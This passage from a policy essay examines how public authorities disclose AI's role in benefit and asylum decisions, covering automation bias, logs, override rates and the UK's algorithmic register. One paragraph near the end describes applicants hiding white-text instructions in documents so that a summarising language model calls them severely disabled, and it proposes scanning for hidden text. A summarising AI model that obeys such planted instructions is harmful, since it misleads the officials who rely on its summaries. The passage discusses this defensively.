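Ellery is better placed than many of these people because she can read the letter, meet the deadline and recognise the error if she sees it. The table shows what she could discover at each of the five levels of disclosure and what more she could learn by asking.

| Level | From the letter alone | If she asks for more |
|---|---|---|
| 0: silence | Something is wrong, but not what | She doesn't know that there is a summary to ask for |
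| 1: binary label | Little more than at level 0 | She must find out what the AI did before she can ask for the summary |
| 2: role-specific disclosure | The AI summary may be the cause | The summary reveals the omission |
| 3: case-level disclosure | The diagnosis is missing, and the official didn't open the letter containing it | She needs nothing more |
| 4: system documentation | The tool is known to leave out diagnoses | The documentation doesn't contain her summary |

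Only level 3 shows her the missing diagnosis without a further request. At level 2, she can find it if the authority has kept the summary and sends it in time.

She might still succeed at the lower levels by luck. If she sent the neurologist's letter again with her review request and the reviewer read it, the authority could correct the decision without anyone mentioning AI. Advisers could sensibly tell every client to do this. But a claimant with 212 pages of records may not know which page to send, and a reviewer who receives all 212 might run them through the same tool.

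Case-level disclosure would help her even if the AI had made no mistake. If the summary had included multiple sclerosis and the official had discounted it, she would know to get a medical opinion instead of pointing to page 143.

However, if nobody had told her the diagnosis, a list of two conditions would look complete to her. An adviser with access to the whole file would then have to compare the summary with the records to find the omission.

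### A short letter and a full file

Applicants and advisers need different things, so an authority could send a short letter and provide the full file on request. Almost all the participants in Yurrita and colleagues' study asked for brief, clear information relevant to their case, and one suggested putting the details at the end for anyone who wanted them. Providing the full file only on request also keeps down the cost of preparing material that most people won't read.

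The objection is that few refused applicants may ask for their files. It is unclear how many do, but a manager at one of the housing authorities that Karusala and colleagues studied reported a low response even to letters offering people a chance to contest a refusal before it happened, and wondered whether the letters had arrived. Asking for a file takes more initiative than answering a letter. If an authority wrongly refuses 200 people and one in ten asks for the file, 180 of them never see the summary that might have revealed the mistake.

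This objection is serious, but it applies to what an authority leaves out of the letter, not to disclosing information in layers. Anything the applicant can check from their own knowledge belongs in the letter. For Ellery, that means the two conditions in the summary and the documents the official opened, which would take two or three lines. For someone ruled out by a data match, it means the date and amount of the bank deposit. Error rates, test results and the tool's version number can stay in the file, since most people would need an adviser to use them.

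A summary of a long asylum interview may contain dozens of statements, any of which could be wrong, and the claimant may not read English. The letter could list the statements the official relied on, in a language the claimant understands, but the claimant might still need the full summary to notice an omission. In such cases the authority would do better to enclose the summary than to wait for a request.

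An authority could also show people the extracted facts before it refuses them. A participant in Yurrita and colleagues' study proposed that, before sending any warning, the city contact people and discuss why the system had flagged them. If Ellery had received the list of two conditions with a week to correct it, she might not have needed to appeal. The delay would hurt people who are waiting for money, so the authority could limit this step to claims it intends to refuse. If someone doesn't reply, the authority shouldn't treat the list as confirmed, because the letter may not have reached them.

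In France, the wait for an explanation can use up the time allowed for going to court. If the time limit started only when the file arrived, applicants who request it could learn what went wrong and still appeal in time. The authority could also ask on the claim form whether the applicant wants copies of its letters sent to an adviser, who would know to request the file even if the applicant didn't.

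## Can recipients rely on what they are told about AI's role?

A description of AI's role helps only if it is true. Ruth Ellery's benefit claim failed after an AI summary left out her multiple sclerosis. She can check a list of her diagnoses against what she knows, but she can't check what an official did. If the authority writes that someone read her hospital letters, she has to believe it or ask the authority for proof, since no one else has any.

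An account of AI's role can mislead recipients without anyone lying. The standard wording usually describes how the office is supposed to work, and officials may honestly overestimate how critically they assessed the software's output.

### What "an official decided" can mean

The statement "an official made this decision" is true whether the official read all 212 pages of Ellery's records and rejected the software's advice or clicked "accept" after 20 seconds.

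Automation bias is the main reason to worry about the second kind of official. Psychologists first documented it in fields such as aviation and healthcare, and they suggest that it occurs because people assume the machine's judgement is better than their own and because checking it takes effort. Benefits offices have many complex tasks and a lot of time pressure. Both can make people rely on software too much, according to research summarised in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a paper on child protection.

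Experiments on public decisions have had less consistent results. Public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed people in the Netherlands a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, though the prediction may still have influenced them.

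In a second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. They didn't find it in a third study, of Dutch civil servants, perhaps because a scandal over false fraud accusations against parents had recently made officials alert to discrimination by algorithms. If selective adherence occurs in real offices, some applicants would get a less sceptical review than others, even though all of them could truthfully be told that "an official reviewed the score".

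A small parole experiment tested whether a warning makes people rely less on AI. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 non-experts in the US to grant or deny parole to fictional candidates. The simulated AI advice was wrong half the time, so someone who ignored it would still have agreed with it about half the time by chance. Participants agreed with it 58.9% of the time when they saw only the advice, and 56.6% when they also saw a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.305).

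The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that the warning reduced reliance on the AI, though it had so few participants that it could have missed a modest effect. Participants who saw the charts treated men and women, and Black and white candidates, more alike than when they decided without AI, so the charts may also have helped in that way. But the participants were lay people with nothing at stake, so the results are weak evidence of how a parole board or a benefits office would behave.

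### Officials who overrule the software

The best contrary evidence comes from real decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* studied staff at a US hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, who use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. Because of a technical fault, some of the scores they saw were wrong. The staff weren't ignoring the tool, since their behaviour changed after it arrived. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overruling the tool could require a supervisor's approval.

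Hotline staff can check a score against other information, including what the caller told them and the family's records. Ellery's official had only an outdated report from her family doctor to check the summary against. An official can overrule a score that looks wrong, but can't tell from a summary alone what it left out. So the most useful thing to disclose about human review is what the official saw apart from the AI's output.

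An official who often disagrees with the software may still not be reviewing cases carefully. Some people reject good advice because it comes from an algorithm, a tendency called algorithm aversion, and an official who distrusts a reliable tool can harm applicants.

In 2022, Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies make flawed tools look legitimate. An agency can answer criticism of a tool by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and that official can be blamed for a system they neither chose nor understand. Green wants agencies to show that the planned oversight works before they adopt a tool.

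The hotline study suggests that Green's first claim is too general, since those staff did catch some errors. But it supports the proposal, because the only way to know whether officials can oversee a particular tool is to test them with it. Testing also matters for decision letters, because a sentence about human review is most reassuring to people who know least about the review, and an authority that hasn't tested its officials can't justify that reassurance.

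### Reasons to call a tool "support"

Authorities have two strong reasons to play down what a tool does. First, several disclosure duties depend on how the tool's role is described, so an authority can owe the applicant much less if an official was "meaningfully" involved, or if the software only summarised or prepared material. Second, admitting to AI use can make people trust an authority somewhat less. An official who drafts a role statement knows that "recommended" may bring legal duties and awkward questions that "supported" probably won't.

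An authority may describe the same tool differently to funders and to applicants. In a business case, it has to promise that the software will save time or change results, while its letter to an applicant suggests that the official did everything as before. The Home Office, for example, maintains that its asylum tools replace no part of the decision, but it measured how much reading time they saved in a pilot. Lawyers and journalists can compare the two accounts and ask what officials stopped doing to save that time.

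Authorities can also exaggerate the software's role. It is convenient for an official to tell an angry applicant that "the system rejected your application", and this hides the person who could have changed the result. But legal incentives mostly favour understating the software's role, and an authority is unlikely to be caught because it controls the evidence.

### The same words in every letter

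The standard wording in an office's letters describes its usual process, which individual cases don't always follow. If the summarising tool breaks down one day and officials read the records themselves, that day's letters will still say that AI summarised them. The opposite mistake is much more harmful, when a letter says "an official checked the summary against your records" but the official was too busy to check.

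Recipients learn even less about their own case from statements that cover a whole department. Australia's Department of Home Affairs added a commitment to its 2026 transparency statement that no AI system makes administrative decisions or takes actions affecting individuals without human review, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Home Affairs*, a web page that uses an AI model to summarise changes to the statement. An applicant can't learn from this whether AI handled their application or what the reviewer looked at. Many other agencies do worse. Australia made such statements compulsory in February 2025, and a year later researchers found that many were hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

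An authority may not know how its staff use AI. The UK's Ministry of Defence keeps no central record of AI use in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the tools produce, as Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*. Those documents aren't decisions about individuals, but a benefits office that worked the same way couldn't honestly tell Ellery that nobody had used AI on her claim, only that it had no record of anyone doing so.

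The general remedy is for authorities to claim only what their records support. If an authority logs which documents an official opened, it can list them. If it doesn't, it could write, "An official made this decision. We do not record which documents officials read." Few authorities would want to admit this, and the embarrassment might persuade some to start keeping records.

### Logs, saved outputs and audits

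For Ellery's claim, a useful log might show that the official opened the AI summary at 10:02 and the family doctor's report at 10:04, and recorded the refusal at 10:11. It would have no entry for the hospital letters. The authority could then write the line in her level 3 letter (the case-level disclosure) without relying on anyone's memory.

Logs are much better at disproving a claim than proving one. If the official never opened the neurologist's letter on the office system, and nobody had printed it, the official didn't read it. But if the log shows the letter open for four minutes, the official may have read it closely or been away from the desk. Time records become less reliable once managers use them to judge staff, because staff can easily leave a document open in the background. They are also a form of surveillance, so an authority should keep them only for a good reason and limit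 who can see them.

The authority also needs to save the summary exactly as the official saw it. Running the tool again may not reproduce it, because a language model can produce different text from the same records, and the supplier may have changed the model since. If Ellery asked for the summary three months later and got a new one that included multiple sclerosis, the authority would appear to have considered a diagnosis that nobody saw.

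A version number helps people other than Ellery. If the authority discovers that version 4.2 tends to drop diagnoses from scanned letters, it can find every refusal that relied on that version and review it. Without the number, it would have to recheck every refusal or wait for people to complain.

Auditors can compare decision letters with the office's logs, which applicants can't do. If they check 300 randomly chosen letters and find no false statement about the official's role, fewer than 1% of all the office's letters probably contain one. That would be good evidence for the office as a whole. But an audit can miss false statements if the logs are incomplete, and it may come long after the deadline for an appeal. It does little for people whose letters were wrong unless the authority also reopens their cases.

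Telling applicants what an official checked might lead officials to check more carefully. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to account for their decisions. An official has a reason to open the hospital letters if Ellery will be told when they weren't opened. Nobody seems to have tested this with decision letters, and some officials might just open the documents without reading them.

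### If officials depart from 1% of recommendations

An override rate is the share of cases in which officials depart from the AI's recommendation. If software recommends a result in 10,000 benefit claims and officials depart from it in 100, the override rate is 1%. Very different kinds of review could produce that rate, as these invented examples show.

| Wrong recommendations | What the 100 departures did | Wrong decisions afterwards |
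|---|---|---|
| 100 | Corrected 100 errors | 0 |
| 1,000 | Corrected 100 errors | 900 |
| 100 | Changed 100 correct recommendations to wrong results | 200 |

In the first row, the officials were perfect. In the second, every departure they made was right, but they missed nine out of ten errors. In the third, they doubled the number of errors.

Because the officials changed only 1% of the recommendations, they can't have corrected more than 100. If other evidence shows that the software is wrong in 5% of cases, they caught at most a fifth of its errors. The 1% figure also makes it fair to say that the software decided the result in practice in most cases, unless the officials would have reached the same results without it.

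To find out, the authority could have other officials decide a random sample of the same claims without seeing the recommendations. If they disagreed with the software in 12% of cases, compared with 1% among officials who saw its advice, the advice would be changing many decisions. Those changes might be improvements, but checking would require a careful review of the claims on which the two groups differed.

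A more direct test is to give officials files with recommendations known to be wrong. If they catch 15 out of 100, the authority can estimate that human review catches about 15% of errors of that kind, with a plausible range of about 9% to 23%, allowing for chance. The files have to be fictional, or the authority has to intercept the results, so that nobody loses a benefit because of the test. Officials who suspect a test may check more carefully than usual.

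The average can hide differences between groups of applicants. Officials might overrule 2% of refusals for one ethnic group and 0.2% for another. That gap would be a reason to look for selective adherence but not proof of it, since the software might make more mistakes about the first group.

A 1% override rate doesn't show whether the official read a particular person's file, though it could support that person's request to see the log. Ellery's summarising tool has no override rate because it made no recommendations for officials to overrule. The closest measure would be how often officials correct its summaries, but a low rate could mean either that the summaries are accurate or that officials never compare them with the records.

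### The UK's register

A public register lets outsiders check an authority's description of a tool, provided the tool is listed. The UK government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template for describing such tools, in November 2021. Few public bodies used it at first. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that there were 59 records by May 2025, 53 of them published in the previous 12 months, after the government made the standard mandatory for central departments. Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* attributes the slow start partly to the large amount of information departments have to search to find the tools they use.

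OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that the number had reached 125 by April 2026 and that the government met its target of publishing records for all identified tools in its departments by the end of 2025.

The target covered only tools that the departments had themselves identified as within the standard's scope by March 2025, so meeting it does not establish full compliance. It left out newer tools and those of the departments' associated public bodies, even though the standard is mandatory for many of these bodies too. Nobody has published a reliable count of the tools that should be in the register, so there is no way to calculate what share of them the 125 records represent.

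An adviser who searches the register and finds nothing can't conclude that the authority used no AI. The Home Office's asylum summary tools were missing from the register when Illingworth looked in 2026, so either the tools weren't on the department's list or the government had not fully met its target.

Even a complete record describes the tool as its owners understand it. The register would be more reliable if an independent body checked a sample of the records against the software in use, just as auditors could check a sample of letters.

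### Which objections apply to a role statement?

Authorities have reasonable objections to publishing too much about their systems. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets them withhold information that could prejudice law enforcement or someone's commercial interests, or help people game a process. These concerns mostly apply to details of how a system works, and only occasionally to a statement of what it did.

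The most serious concern about disclosing fraud controls is that people will game them. If an authority reveals that it investigates every claim with more than three changes of address, some fraudsters will report only three. Telling claimants only that software scored their claim for fraud risk gives fraudsters nothing to adjust. A person who learns of an investigation while it is under way might destroy evidence, so the authority may have to wait before telling them. That reason for waiting is usually much weaker once the authority has refused the claim.

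An applicant could misuse even a simple role statement by hiding instructions in documents they know a language model will summarise. For instance, white text could tell the model to describe the applicant as severely disabled. The authority has to guard against this anyway, because people will find out about its tools. Scanning documents for hidden text is a better defence than keeping the tool secret from honest applicants.

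Trade secrecy can justify withholding source code or the details of how a supplier built its model. A competitor seems unlikely to learn anything from "an AI tool summarised your medical records", or from two pages about Ellery's health. It is less clear whether trade secrecy can justify withholding a score and its main factors, but a court or regulator can examine the disputed details privately, as under the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling.

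Keeping a statement about AI's role accurate takes more work than writing it. If an office refuses 200,000 claims a year and an official spends two minutes on each recording what they checked, that takes about 6,700 hours, roughly the work of four full-time staff. Automatic logs should take less staff time once the office has built them. An authority with old software and no logs could reasonably start with its most serious decisions, as long as its letters don't describe checks it can't confirm.

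Overload is a concern about long disclosures, so it hardly applies to two sentences about the AI's role. But officials can be overloaded as well as applicants. In the parole experiment, Daish and colleagues found that adding the bias charts lowered participants' ease-of-use rating for the system from 73 to 65 out of 100. If officials have to record so much about their checking that they have less time to check, their decisions will be worse even though the account of their role is more complete.
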